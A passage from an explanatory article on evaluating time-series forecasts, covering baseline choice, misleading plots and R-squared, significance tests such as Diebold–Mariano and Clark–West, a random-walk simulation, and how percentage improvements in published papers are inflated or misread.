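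A baseline that is strong at one horizon can therefore be weak at another. Thirty steps ahead, a researcher could truthfully report a squared error 39% below the naive forecast's, but forecasting the mean would give an error 36% below it. For any series of this kind, the best possible forecast has at most 25% less squared error than the better of the two baselines, and it reaches that limit at the horizon where the two baselines have equal error.

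### Which baseline for which series

A random walk is the case $\phi = 1$. The series has no mean to return to, and the naive forecast is the best possible at every horizon, so any model that beats it does so by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues give stock prices, wind speed and wind power as examples of series close to a random walk.

The derivation and the usual advice for seasonal series lead to this rule:

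| Series | Horizon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around a fixed level | Any | Training mean |
| Random walk | Any | Naive forecast |
| Random walk with a steady drift | Any | Naive forecast plus the average past change per step |
| Persistent, but returns to its mean | Short, while $\phi^h$ is above one half | Naive forecast |
| Persistent, but returns to its mean | Long | Training mean |
| Seasonal | More than a few steps | Seasonal naive forecast |
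| Seasonal and persistent | A few steps | Both naive forecasts |

Researchers most obviously break the rule when they forecast seasonal series over long horizons. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly see papers at leading machine-learning conferences that compare a new model only with non-seasonal methods in this setting.

Some features of the data can make an otherwise suitable baseline perform badly. A sudden change of level in the training data distorts the training mean, which averages over both levels, but soon stops affecting the naive forecast. An outlier at the forecast origin has little effect on the training mean, but a naive forecast from a fixed origin repeats it over the whole horizon. The naive forecast is also very poor on a series that tends to alternate above and below its mean. If the lag-one autocorrelation is $\phi = -0.8$, for example, its one-step-ahead R-squared is −2.6.

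The rule also has to work on real series, which rarely fit one row of the table. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, describes free forecasting software that he developed and tests it on 59 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. The average MASE of the two naive forecasts was:

| Months ahead | Naive forecast | Seasonal naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
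| 6 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The naive and seasonal naive forecasts are identical at 12 months, because the last observation then comes from the same calendar month as the target. At 3 and 6 months the seasonal naive forecast had the lower average MASE, but on the median series its RMSE was 24% higher than the naive forecast's at 3 months and 9% higher at 6. Its lower average probably comes from a minority of strongly seasonal series on which the naive forecast fails badly. A researcher with a mixed collection should therefore choose a baseline for each series.

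Both naive forecasts were weak baselines at short horizons on these data. AutoARIMA, a standard statistical method that chooses its own lags and differencing, had an average MASE of 0.51 one month ahead, against 0.83 for the naive forecast. On the median series, its RMSE was 23% lower than the naive forecast's. A new model with an RMSE 15% lower than the naive forecast's would still be less accurate than AutoARIMA, which anyone can run with one line of code.

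The US unemployment rate shows how a badly chosen baseline can make a model look much better than it is. The official series that Gogas used is already seasonally adjusted, so the value from the same month last year has no special relevance. One month ahead, the seasonal naive forecast had an RMSE of 1.98 percentage points, compared with 0.82 for the naive forecast. A researcher who compared a model only with the seasonal naive forecast could report a 58% lower error even if the model just repeated last month's rate.

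A forecaster who doesn't know which baseline suits a series can use the training data to choose one. Gogas's software picks the stronger of the naive forecast and the training mean this way, then compares every model with it. Baselines, like models, need to be chosen before looking at the test data, because when several are compared on the test set, part of the best one's lead is due to luck.

### Why plots deceive

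Many papers support their error scores with a chart of forecasts and actual values. If the forecaster moves the origin forward after every step, the naive forecast is the series shifted one step to the right. On a chart with hundreds of points, the naive forecast and the actual values almost coincide.

Hewamalage and colleagues say the illusion comes from confusing two distances. Readers notice the horizontal gap between the lines, which is only one step wide, but the forecast error is the vertical gap on a given date, which is largest where the lines are steep. If a share index drops 200 points in a day, the naive forecast is wrong by 200 points that day, but on the chart it seems to follow the fall almost perfectly.

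Plots can also make a good forecast look bad. On a random walk, no forecast has a lower expected squared error than the naive forecast. But when it is made from a fixed origin, the naive forecast plots as a flat line, which looks like a broken model because the series clearly won't stay constant.

In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They tried five linear regressions and 24 configurations of recurrent neural networks, half of them LSTMs, using inputs such as interest rates, unemployment and measures of market volatility. They trained each network configuration 30 times and tested on 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025.

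The naive forecast had an RMSE of 53.16 index points, and none of the 29 configurations had a lower RMSE on average. The best, a recurrent network with three layers, averaged 53.97. The plotted predictions follow the index closely, but errors of this size are hard to see on a chart that covers four years. The naive forecast's typical error was about 0.8% of the index level.

A high correlation is no more informative than the chart. The naive forecast's correlation with the index was 0.9973, and every model's was nearly the same. On a random walk, this kind of score depends mainly on the length of the test period. The variance of $n$ test values is half the average squared difference between two values picked at random. Two points of a random walk that are $k$ steps apart differ with variance $k\sigma^2$, and the average gap between two random points is about $n/3$. The variance of the test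 values is therefore about $n\sigma^2/6$ on average, while the one-step error of the naive forecast stays at $\sigma^2$. This gives

$$R^2_{\text{naive}} \approx 1 - \frac{6}{n}.$$

The formula gives 0.90 for 60 test points and 0.994 for 966. Squaring the S&P 500 correlation of 0.9973 gives 0.995, which is about what a random walk of that length would produce.

Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot of forecasts against actual values, which removes the time axis and with it the horizontal gap. This is not enough for a series like the S&P 500, because a correlation of 0.997 puts all the points close to the diagonal. A plot of predicted changes against actual changes is more revealing. The naive forecast always predicts a change of zero, so a model can improve on it only if its predicted changes are related to the actual ones.

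### Testing a difference in error

Error scores also vary by chance. Sitaula and Opitz trained a single-layer recurrent network without LSTM units 180 times. The best run had an RMSE of 52.99, slightly below the naive forecast's, but every configuration did worse than the naive forecast on average. A researcher who reported only the best run could claim to have beaten the naive forecast. Significance tests are meant to distinguish such lucky results from real improvements, but the common ones test different hypotheses.

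The most widely used is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each test date, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the baseline's (or does the same with another measure of loss). Call this difference $d_t$ and its average $\bar d$. If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, $\bar d$ should be close to zero relative to its standard error. For forecasts one step ahead, the statistic is

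$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

The test assumes that the differences have a stable average and that the correlation between them fades as they get further apart in time. In large samples, the average difference is approximately normal even when the errors are not, although Hewamalage and colleagues describe the test as assuming normal data. Forecasts several steps ahead need a different standard error, because some of the same unexpected events affect successive forecasts, which makes their errors correlated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the variance estimated with this correction is frequently negative in small samples, which leaves the researcher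 without a valid test statistic.

Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to averages of ten networks. The three-layer recurrent network had an RMSE of 53.71 and the LSTM 53.90, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.18 against the naive forecast. They conclude that the test set was too small to show which forecast is better, not that the networks are as good as the naive forecast.

A complication arises when the model contains the baseline as a special case. A regression on today's value and five other predictors becomes the naive forecast if today's value gets a weight of 1 and everything else 0. Suppose those are the true weights. The regression still has to estimate them, and, as with any useless predictors, this adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, write the comparison as follows, where $f_1$ is the baseline's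 forecast, $f_2$ the larger model's, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their errors:

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = -2\,e_1(f_1 - f_2) - (f_1 - f_2)^2 .$$

If the extra predictors are useless, the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term can't be positive. So the larger model should do worse on the test set, even though the two forecasts would be identical with the true weights. Clark and West add the average of $(f_1-f_2)^2$ back to the difference before testing it, and they test only whether the larger model is better.

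In their 48 sets of simulations, when the small model was true, the unadjusted test at a nominal 10% level typically rejected it less than 1% of the time, while the adjusted test rejected it about 8% of the time. Their theory covers models fitted by least squares, and they warn that some of it may not apply to nonlinear models.

Because of this adjustment, the Clark–West test checks only whether the extra predictors contain any information, like the test that shuffles the outcomes. A model can therefore pass it even if its squared error is higher than the naive forecast's. That may suit a paper about whether interest rates contain information about future share prices, but a paper that claims better forecasts needs the Diebold–Mariano test.

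*Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) proposes a version of the Diebold–Mariano test that adds a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator. Researchers can use it without first determining whether the models overlap.

Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (SPA) accounts for a search over many models. Its null hypothesis is that none of them has a lower expected loss than the baseline. The researcher divides each model's average advantage over the baseline by its standard error and keeps the largest value. The researcher then removes the models' apparent advantages, resamples blocks of the test period many times, and records the largest value each time. The p-value is the share of these resampled maximums that exceed the original one. The test also requires loss differences that behave the same way throughout the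 test period, and it corrects only for the models the researcher includes.

White's Reality Check is an older test of the same hypothesis. It doesn't divide by the standard error, and it treats even very poor models as if they were as good as the baseline. A few erratic models can then produce such large maximums by chance that the test fails to detect a good model.

### A simulation on random walks

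Gogas compared these tests with looser ways of declaring success, on data where he knew the right answer. He simulated 100 data sets for each of four designs. Every data set has 300 monthly observations of a target and five predictors:

- **Design A:** the target is a random walk, and the predictors are persistent series unrelated to it.
- **Design B:** the target is a random walk with drift, and the predictors are unrelated random walks.
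- **Design C:** last month's value of one predictor explains 5% of the variance of the target's monthly change.
- **Design D:** the same predictor explains 30%.

His software used the first 240 months for training and the last 60 for testing. It forecast the target's level one month ahead from the current level and the five predictors. The ten models were linear regression, nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting, a neural network, three support vector machines and a combination of models. The software tuned each model and chose one of the ten by cross-validation within the training period, always validating on data later than the data it had fitted. The table gives the percentage of data sets that count as a success under each rule.

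| Rule | A: random walk | B: random walk with drift | C: weak signal | D: strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected model has a test R² of at least 0.5 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Best of ten models on the test set beats the naive forecast | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Selected model beats the naive forecast, no test | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Selected model beats it with Diebold–Mariano p < 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
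| Clark–West test of the selected model, p < 0.05 | 7 | 13 | 23 | 85 |
| SPA test over all ten models, p < 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 43 |
| Reality Check over all ten models, p < 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high R-squared is nearly useless as evidence of a signal here, because it appears almost as often when there is nothing to find as when the signal is strong. The median R-squared on the random walks was 0.84, compared with about 0.90 from the formula for the naive forecast with 60 test months. The median should be somewhat lower, because a few walks that wander far raise the average variance in that formula and because most of the selected models were worse than the naive forecast.

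Picking the best of the ten models on the test set produced a false success in 32% of the random-walk data sets. Choosing the model beforehand only reduced this to 21–25%, because a single model can also do well by chance over 60 months. Adding the Diebold–Mariano test brought the rate down to 0–1%. These rates are approximate because each design had only 100 data sets, and a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

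Gogas counts every success in design B as false. But the best forecast in that design is the last value plus the drift, so a model that learned the drift could have had a small real advantage over the plain naive forecast. Design A doesn't have this problem, and its results are nearly the same.

Gogas was also evaluating his own software. His application recommends preselecting a model and using a Diebold–Mariano test, and he chose the looser rules to compare with that procedure. The main result doesn't depend much on trust in him, because it follows from the mathematics of random walks, and he has published the simulated data and scripts. He also reports that the simulation exposed a bug. When no model beat the baseline, the software gave an SPA p-value close to 0 instead of 1, so the test rejected in 22% and 32% of the random-walk data sets. The table has the corrected figures.

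### Missed signals and why the tests disagree

The strict rule also missed most of the real signals, detecting the weak one in 5% of data sets and the strong one in 36%. Many of these misses come from the short test period. Suppose a forecaster knew the exact relationship in advance, and the signal and the noise were normal and independent from month to month. With 60 test months, the Diebold–Mariano test would detect the weak signal only about 13% of the time and the strong one about 60%. To detect the weak signal 80% of the time, this forecaster would need roughly 600 test months, or 50 years. The models in the simulation had to estimate the relationship, and their estimation errors caused the additional misses.

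A non-significant result on a short test set is therefore poor evidence that a model has no skill. (When researchers pool very many errors, the opposite problem appears, and trivial differences become significant.)

In the strong-signal design, the Clark–West test detected the signal in 85% of data sets, the SPA test in 43%, the Diebold–Mariano rule in 36% and the Reality Check in none. The Clark–West test detects more because it doesn't penalize the model for its estimation noise. But it also gave a positive result in 13% of the data sets in design B, where the predictors are random walks. Two unrelated random walks can move together for years by chance. The models in the simulation also include trees and neural networks, which Clark and West's theory doesn't cover. Gogas therefore uses the test only as supporting evidence.

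The Diebold–Mariano rule is conservative for two reasons. First, on a random walk, estimation noise makes the selected model worse than the naive forecast, so the test's null hypothesis of equal expected loss doesn't hold. Second, the rule requires the model to be ahead as well as a significant two-sided test, so even if the two forecasts were equally good, the model would pass only 2.5% of the time, not 5%.

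Estimation noise also counts against the models in the SPA test, but the test checks only for an advantage over the baseline, and it can detect one in any of the ten models even when cross-validation has selected a poor one. In this simulation it detected more real signals than the Diebold–Mariano rule and kept false successes at or below 5%. The Reality Check used the same ten models but had no power, probably because some of them were poor.

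The true process behind the 59 M4 series is unknown, but there is still a large gap between how often the selected model had a lower RMSE than the baseline and how often the difference was statistically significant. For forecasts one month ahead, the model had a lower RMSE on 69% of the series, and the difference was significant on 44% under the Diebold–Mariano test. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the figures were 36% and 8%.

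On the unemployment data, gradient boosting had an RMSE 19% below the naive forecast's at twelve months ahead, the kind of result researchers would be tempted to report. However, cross-validation on the training data had selected linear regression, and the SPA test over all ten models gave a p-value of 0.12. Gogas treats the advantage of gradient boosting as a hypothesis to test on new data.

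## Percentages, percentage points and claimed improvements

A claim such as "an RMSE 19% below the naive forecast's" names the measure and the baseline. Many papers omit one or the other, and the same gain can then appear as very different numbers.

Suppose a new model lowers the RMSE on a test set from 10 to 9, and the mean predictor's MSE on that test set is 400. The MSE falls from 100 to 81, and R-squared rises from 1 − 100/400 = 0.75 to 1 − 81/400 = 0.7975. A researcher could truthfully report any of these:

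- a 10% cut in RMSE
- a 19% cut in MSE
- a gain of 4.75 percentage points of R-squared
- a 6.3% increase in R-squared, since 0.7975/0.75 = 1.063

If the RMSE falls by a fraction $c$, the MSE falls by a fraction $1-(1-c)^2 = 2c - c^2$, so for small gains the percentage reduction in MSE is almost double that in RMSE.

The invented abstract at the start claimed an R-squared of 0.84, "12% better than an LSTM". That could mean at least four things:

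| Meaning of "12% better" | LSTM's R² | Cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MSE is 12% lower | 0.82 | 12% |
| RMSE is 12% lower | 0.79 | 23% |
| R² is 12% higher | 0.75 | 36% |
| R² is 12 points higher | 0.72 | 43% |

### Points of R-squared

One minus R-squared is the model's MSE as a share of the reference forecast's. On the same test data, a rise in R-squared therefore cuts the squared error by

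$$\frac{R^2_{\text{new}} - R^2_{\text{old}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{old}}}.$$

A two-percentage-point gain in R-squared removes 40% of the remaining squared error (0.02/0.05) when R-squared rises from 0.95 to 0.97, but about 2% (0.02/0.90) when it rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

The number of points also depends on the reference's MSE. In the first example, if the reference had an MSE of 200, the same fall in MSE from 100 to 81 would be a gain of 9.5 points instead of 4.75. The cut in squared error would still be 19%.

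Because R-squared has no lower limit, a gain in percentage points can be very large if the old model was bad enough. Ukwatta Hewage and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Weather Correlation*, forecast the electricity use of two Melbourne houses five minutes ahead. They gave an LSTM the previous two hours of consumption, and gave a simpler neural network only daily weather data and the time of day. For the first house, they report in the abstract an R-squared of 0.883 for the LSTM and −0.055 for the weather network, a difference of "93.8 percentage points". These values imply that the LSTM's squared error was 89% lower.

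### Large gains over weak baselines

Ukwatta Hewage and Wu also scored two simple forecasts for that house. Their results show how a percentage gain over one baseline can hide a loss to another:

| Forecast | R² | Weather network's squared error compared with this forecast's |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive (same time yesterday) | −0.401 | 25% lower |
| Weather network | −0.055 | Equal |
| Naive (last reading) | 0.878 | 8.6 times as high |

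As with the US unemployment rate, the seasonal naive forecast is the wrong baseline here.

The naive forecast, which copies the last reading, accounts for 93.3 of the 93.8 points. The LSTM adds the remaining half point, which reduces the naive forecast's squared error by about 4% and its RMSE by about 2%. These conversions are approximate because the LSTM and the weather network had test sets of different sizes. Even this small gain is doubtful, because Ukwatta Hewage and Wu trained each model only once, and elsewhere in the paper they give the LSTM's R-squared as 0.878, the same as the naive forecast's. Their main conclusion, that recent consumption is far more useful than daily weather at this time scale, is well supported. But the naive forecast alone is enough to show it, and the abstract leaves out the naive forecast's score.

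For the second house, which has solar panels, the abstract reports a gain of 45.5 points. The gain over the naive forecast was 1.4 points, or 9% of that forecast's squared error. According to the paper's list of limitations, the LSTM ran only on the first house, and the figure for the second house comes from a stand-in model.

Percentage improvements vary widely with the baseline, even when every baseline is a published neural network. *STELLA* (2025), which adapts a large language model to forecasting, reports an MSE 16% lower than that of PatchTST and 56% lower than that of Crossformer, both transformer-based forecasting models. Against three other models, the reduction is between 20% and 25%. If all these percentages come from the same averages, PatchTST's MSE was already about 48% below Crossformer's (0.44/0.84 = 0.52), so switching from Crossformer to PatchTST would have achieved most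 of the 56% reduction.

A baseline can also be strong on some series in a collection and weak on others. *EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, divides every model's error by that of a weekly naive forecast. It warns that this baseline is weak for wind and solar power, so readers should expect ratios well below one for those series.

### Errors that are already percentages

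If a model's MAPE falls from 12% to 9%, it drops by three percentage points, or 25%. "A 3% improvement" could describe this drop, but it could also describe a fall from 12% to 11.64%.

Bansal (2026), in *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, uses both kinds of number. He trained three models on hourly electricity demand in Chandigarh, India, first to predict demand itself and then to predict its change from the last observed hour. LightGBM is a method that combines many decision trees. The MAPE one hour ahead was:

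| Model | Predicting demand | Predicting the change | Gain in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.67% | 2.55% | 3.12 | 55% |
| LightGBM | 5.57% | 2.67% | 2.90 | 52% |
| Transformer | 6.96% | 3.50% | 3.46 | 49.7% |

The abstract describes these gains as "over 50%" and the introduction as "over 2.5% MAPE". The transformer improved by the most percentage points, but its relative improvement was just under 50%.

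Nearly all of the improvement comes from switching the target. When both models predict changes, the LSTM's MAPE is 0.12 percentage points, or 4.5%, below LightGBM's. The table leaves out the naive forecast, which always predicts a change of zero, so a reader can't tell how much of the 55% improvement comes from what the LSTM learned and how much comes from starting at the last observed value.

Rounding also makes percentage improvements less certain when the errors are small. *From ARIMA to Attention* (Veluru, Marella and Erukude, 2026) reports a MAPE of 3.8% for a transformer and 4.2% for the next best network, and calls this difference of 0.4 percentage points a 9.5% improvement. Both figures are rounded to one decimal place, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 7% to 12%. The abstract gives the 3.8% but no baseline's error.

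### Averaging across series

Suppose method A has half of method B's error on one series and twice its error on another. Dividing A's error by B's gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. Dividing B's error by A's gives 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse than A.

The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because swapping the methods always gives its reciprocal. For two ratios, it is the square root of their product, which here is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$.

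With arithmetic averages, the choice of baseline can even reverse a ranking. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) makes this point about measurements of computer speed, and the arithmetic is the same for forecast errors:

| | Method A | Method B | Naive | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on series 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Error on series 2 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Average ratio to naive | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 1.25 |
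| Average ratio to seasonal naive | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Geometric mean ratio to either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A wins if the researcher divides by the naive forecast's errors, and B wins if the researcher divides by the seasonal naive forecast's errors. The geometric mean gives a tie with either baseline, because changing the baseline multiplies every method's score by the same factor.

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the geometric mean also has a weakness, because a nearly perfect result on one series can outweigh poor results on all the others. If a model's error is 0.001 times the baseline's on one series and 1.5 times on nine others, the geometric mean is 0.72. The model appears to cut the typical error by 28%, although its error is 50% higher than the baseline's on nine of the ten series. Shchur and colleagues reduce this effect by replacing any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01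 and any above 100 with 100. In this example, the mean rises to 0.91, so the model still appears better than the baseline.

Very small errors in the denominator cause the opposite problem with arithmetic averages. Suppose a baseline has errors of 10, 10 and 0.1 megawatts on three days and a model has errors of 5, 5 and 1. The daily ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 10. They average 3.67, which makes the model look far worse than the baseline. Dividing the model's total error by the baseline's total gives 11/20.1, or 0.55. *EnergyBench* averages the errors within each series before dividing, so one day with a tiny baseline error can't dominate the result. This doesn't help if a whole series is flat. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of computer monitoring data, leaves the errors on such series undivided and averages them separately.

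Adding up errors before calculating a percentage makes sense within a series but not across series with different units. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to choose forecasting tools and revise their output, and tests it on ten datasets of transformer temperatures, wind power and electricity prices. The model has a lower squared error than the best rival on nine of the ten datasets, and the average of the ten percentage changes is a reduction of 8.4%. Adding up the squared errors before calculating the percentage would give a reduction of 2.7%, because the wind dataset makes up almost half of the total. The 8.4% is more meaningful, as long as readers understand that it weights every dataset equally.

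### Gains on selected horizons and datasets

A researcher can also make a gain look larger by choosing which result to highlight. *TS2Vec-Ensemble* (2025) highlights a 16% cut in MSE on one dataset at a horizon of 672 steps. Its average MSE fell from 0.116 to 0.110, a cut of 5%. The paper gives both figures, so readers can see that the 16% cut is unusually large.

When Bansal's day-ahead transformer predicted changes in demand instead of demand itself, its MAPE fell from 7.47% to 6.88% for the 24th hour but rose from 7.06% to 7.65% averaged over all 24 hours. The abstract's statement that this method benefits neural networks for day-ahead forecasting therefore holds for the transformer only at the 24th hour. The text also compares the transformer's 6.88% for the 24th hour with LightGBM's 24-hour average of 7.81%. On the same measure, the transformer's error is 18% lower than LightGBM's at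 the 24th hour (6.88% against 8.38%) and 2% lower on average (7.65% against 7.81%).

"Up to" claims report only the most favorable comparison. *FreDN* (An, You et al., AAAI 2026) claims in its abstract that its network outperforms state-of-the-art methods "by up to 10%". The abstract doesn't identify the dataset, horizon, error measure or competing method. In the main table, which averages MSE over four horizons, the network's MSE is 3% to 6% lower than that of each dataset's best competing method on six datasets, and 1.3% higher on the seventh, which contains road traffic data. The geometric mean across all seven is a 3.6% reduction. The 10% presumably comes from a single horizon or a weaker competing method.

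The same table could be used to claim a much larger improvement. On the ETTh2 dataset, FreDN's MSE is 32% below that of DLinear, a simple linear model. But DLinear did worst of all the models compared on ETTh2, while on two other datasets it came closest to FreDN.

### Gains smaller than the noise

In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) ask what has really improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003. In their sample of published results, three recent methods have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on one dataset. Differences this small can come from the random seed, which sets the starting point of a model's training.

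*OrangeTree* (2026) trained its model with five seeds on three datasets. On the smallest, ETTh1, the average MSE was 0.432, against 0.438 for the closest rival. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.008, larger than the 0.006 gap. An average of five runs varies less than a single run, with a standard error of about 0.004, but the table gives no standard deviation for the rival. On the other two datasets, the gaps were 0.008 and 0.011 and the standard deviation was only 0.001, so the choice of seed probably doesn't explain those gaps.

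Seed noise varies greatly between models and datasets. In *ECHO* (2026), which corrects the forecasts of time series foundation models, the standard deviation across three seeds was below 1.4% of the average MSE in almost every case. *GNA* (2026) measured the noise of an ordinary neural network on twelve datasets and found a median of 4%, but up to 20% on road traffic data. A 10% gain over a single run of that network could easily be luck. *GNA*'s method had squared errors 57% to 64% lower on three of the traffic datasets, far beyond the seed noise.

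Training with more seeds doesn't remove the luck of the test period, because every run is tested on the same days. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) split the 28-day test period of a large retail sales competition into two halves. On one measure, the correlation between the methods' rankings in the two halves was −0.14, even with more than 40,000 series. Part of the difference in rankings may be due to the longer forecast horizon in the second half. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) scores foundation models on new data every week, and over four consecutive weeks the lead alternated among four models.

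The choice of datasets adds further uncertainty. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) calculated the smallest difference that each of six public leaderboards could reliably detect. On five of them, this difference was 3.6 to 19 times the typical gap between adjacent entries in the top ten.

### When percentages are useful

Percentages are still often the best way to state a gain. Hewamalage and colleagues note that an MAE of 10 is probably good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1. Converting sales to another currency also changes the MAE without changing the forecasts, but a percentage cut in error is the same in any unit. Unlike a gain in R-squared points, it is also the same whether the reference is the training mean or the test mean. Researchers can therefore compare percentage cuts across datasets if they use the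 same measure and the same kind of baseline.

Hewamalage and colleagues also point out that a MAPE of 1% could be good or bad, depending on how easy the series is to forecast. A cut in MAPE relative to a named baseline is more informative.

A percentage can't show how much a gain is worth. Halving an error of 0.2 megawatts may make no difference to a grid operator, while a 5% cut in an error of 200 megawatts could matter a lot. In finance, even smaller gains can be valuable. Papers can solve this by printing both errors next to the percentage. In the opening example, a reader who knows that the RMSE fell from 10 to 9 and that the mean predictor's MSE is 400 can calculate every number in the list.

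## Negative and near-zero R-squared in published studies

A negative R-squared can come from a worthless model, from the way the software averaged its scores, or from a true relationship that is too weak to estimate well. Researchers nevertheless often judge a model useful if its R-squared is above zero and worthless if it is below.

### A psychology experiment with an R-squared of −0.88

Rocca and Yarkoni (2021), in *Putting Psychology to the Test*, argue that psychologists should judge models by how well they predict the behavior of new people, as machine-learning researchers do. One of their examples comes from Many Labs, a project in which 36 labs repeated the same classic experiments. In one experiment, participants imagined having a ticket to see their favorite football team on a freezing day. Some imagined they had paid for it and others that it was free, and all rated from 1 to 9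 how likely they were to go. People tend to give higher ratings when they imagine having paid, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect.

The model is a regression with a single predictor, paid or free. In the 15 labs where the effect was statistically significant, the median R-squared was 0.051 on the data used to fit the model and −0.128 in ten-fold cross-validation. Rocca and Yarkoni attribute the gap to overfitting.

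Overfitting is a surprising explanation for a model with one yes-or-no predictor. Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, reran the code and looked closely at the worst result, an R-squared of −0.881 for 113 participants at Koç University in Istanbul. This number is the average of ten scores, one per fold. Two of the folds had very similar models but very different scores:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 9 |
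|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating, free ticket | 6.66 | 6.39 |
| Predicted rating, paid ticket | 7.81 | 7.58 |
| R-squared | 0.019 | −8.077 |

The difference was in the test data. The 11 ratings in fold 9 averaged 8.73, with most at 9 and none below 7. The published figures fit nine 9s, one 8 and one 7. Always predicting 8.73 would give an RMSE of 0.6 points on these ratings, compared with about 1.9 for the model.

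However, nobody could have known the fold's mean rating of 8.73 in advance. Always predicting 6.91, the mean of the 102 training ratings, would have given an R-squared of about −8.7, which is worse than the model's. With the training mean as the reference, the model's R-squared in its worst fold is therefore about 0.06.

Fold 9 accounts for −0.81 of the −0.881, and the other nine folds average about −0.08. When Simmons used three larger folds instead of ten, the R-squared for this lab rose to 0.027, and most of the 15 labs had positive scores. The models looked better even though they were trained on two thirds of the data instead of nine tenths, because the test mean has a smaller advantage in a larger fold.

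Pooling the errors from all ten folds before calculating R-squared also raised the lowest score among the 15 labs from −0.881 to −0.151, and the median from −0.128 to −0.031.

Simmons then checked for overfitting directly by comparing errors on the training data with errors on new people. The mean absolute error was slightly larger on new people, but never by more than 0.06 points on the nine-point scale. In 13 of the 15 labs, the RMSE was slightly smaller on new people. (If he averaged the RMSE over folds, this may be an artifact, because an average of square roots is never higher than the square root of the average.) Errors this similar rule out severe overfitting, but they don't show that the model is useful, since the mean predictor would also have similar errors on both sets.

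Rocca and Yarkoni's broader argument, that a significant effect can be useless for prediction, doesn't depend on this figure. They contrast the ticket experiment with one in which participants guess the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that is far too high or too low. In that experiment, the number a person saw explains 57% of the variance, both in the training data and in new people. They also simulate regressions with ten predictors and show that in small samples the training R-squared greatly overstates accuracy on new data, which is real overfitting.

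They are also partly right about the tickets. The median effect across all the labs was about 0.31 standard deviations, or roughly 2% of the variance. Tipton's break-even formula shows that a single predictor must explain about 3% of the variance for a regression on 100 people to predict as well as the mean. Thirteen of the 15 labs had fewer than 300 participants. A slightly negative score is therefore normal for a real effect of this size in a small lab.

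Rocca and Yarkoni go further and conclude that the model can't use the ticket condition to improve its predictions at all, because R-squared falls from 0.02 in the training data to −0.02 in cross-validation when they combine all 36 labs. But the combined sample has more than 4,000 people, so overfitting one coefficient should lower R-squared by less than 0.001. Using the test mean as the baseline also gives it only a tiny advantage in random folds of 400 people. Something else must explain most of the drop. The folds may have followed the order of the labs, so that each fold had a different average rating.

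### Why a tiny R-squared can be valuable for stock returns

An R-squared of 0.02 would be low in most fields but unusually high for forecasts of monthly stock returns. The economists Goyal and Welch tested many variables that earlier studies had linked to future returns, such as interest rates and the ratio of dividends to prices. The historical mean almost always gave better forecasts than regressions on these variables, and their work made it a prominent baseline.

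Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that an investor would not have used some of those regressions unmodified. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were cheap relative to earnings, which should predict high returns. But the regression, fitted on a short history, had estimated the opposite relationship and forecast that shares would do worse than Treasury bills. Campbell and Thompson ignored a predictor while its coefficient had the wrong sign and replaced any negative forecast with zero. With these two rules, most of the predictors did better than the historical mean.

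The gains were small. One of the better predictors, average earnings over ten years divided by the current share price, had a monthly R-squared of 0.43%, which means an RMSE only 0.2% lower than the historical mean's. To judge whether this is worth anything, Campbell and Thompson consider an investor who divides money between shares and Treasury bills and dislikes variance. The investor can hold more shares when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low. If $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of shares (their average return above Treasury bills, divided by its standard deviation), using the forecast raises the investor's average return above Treasury bills by the proportion

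$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{1+S^2}{S^2} \approx \frac{R^2}{S^2}.$$

The monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, so its square, $S^2$, is about 1.2%, and an R-squared of 0.43% raises the average return by 0.43/1.2, or 36%. Such a small R-squared is valuable here because an investor's average return without a forecast is also small relative to the monthly noise. The 36% overstates the benefit, since the investor also takes more risk and the formula leaves out trading costs.

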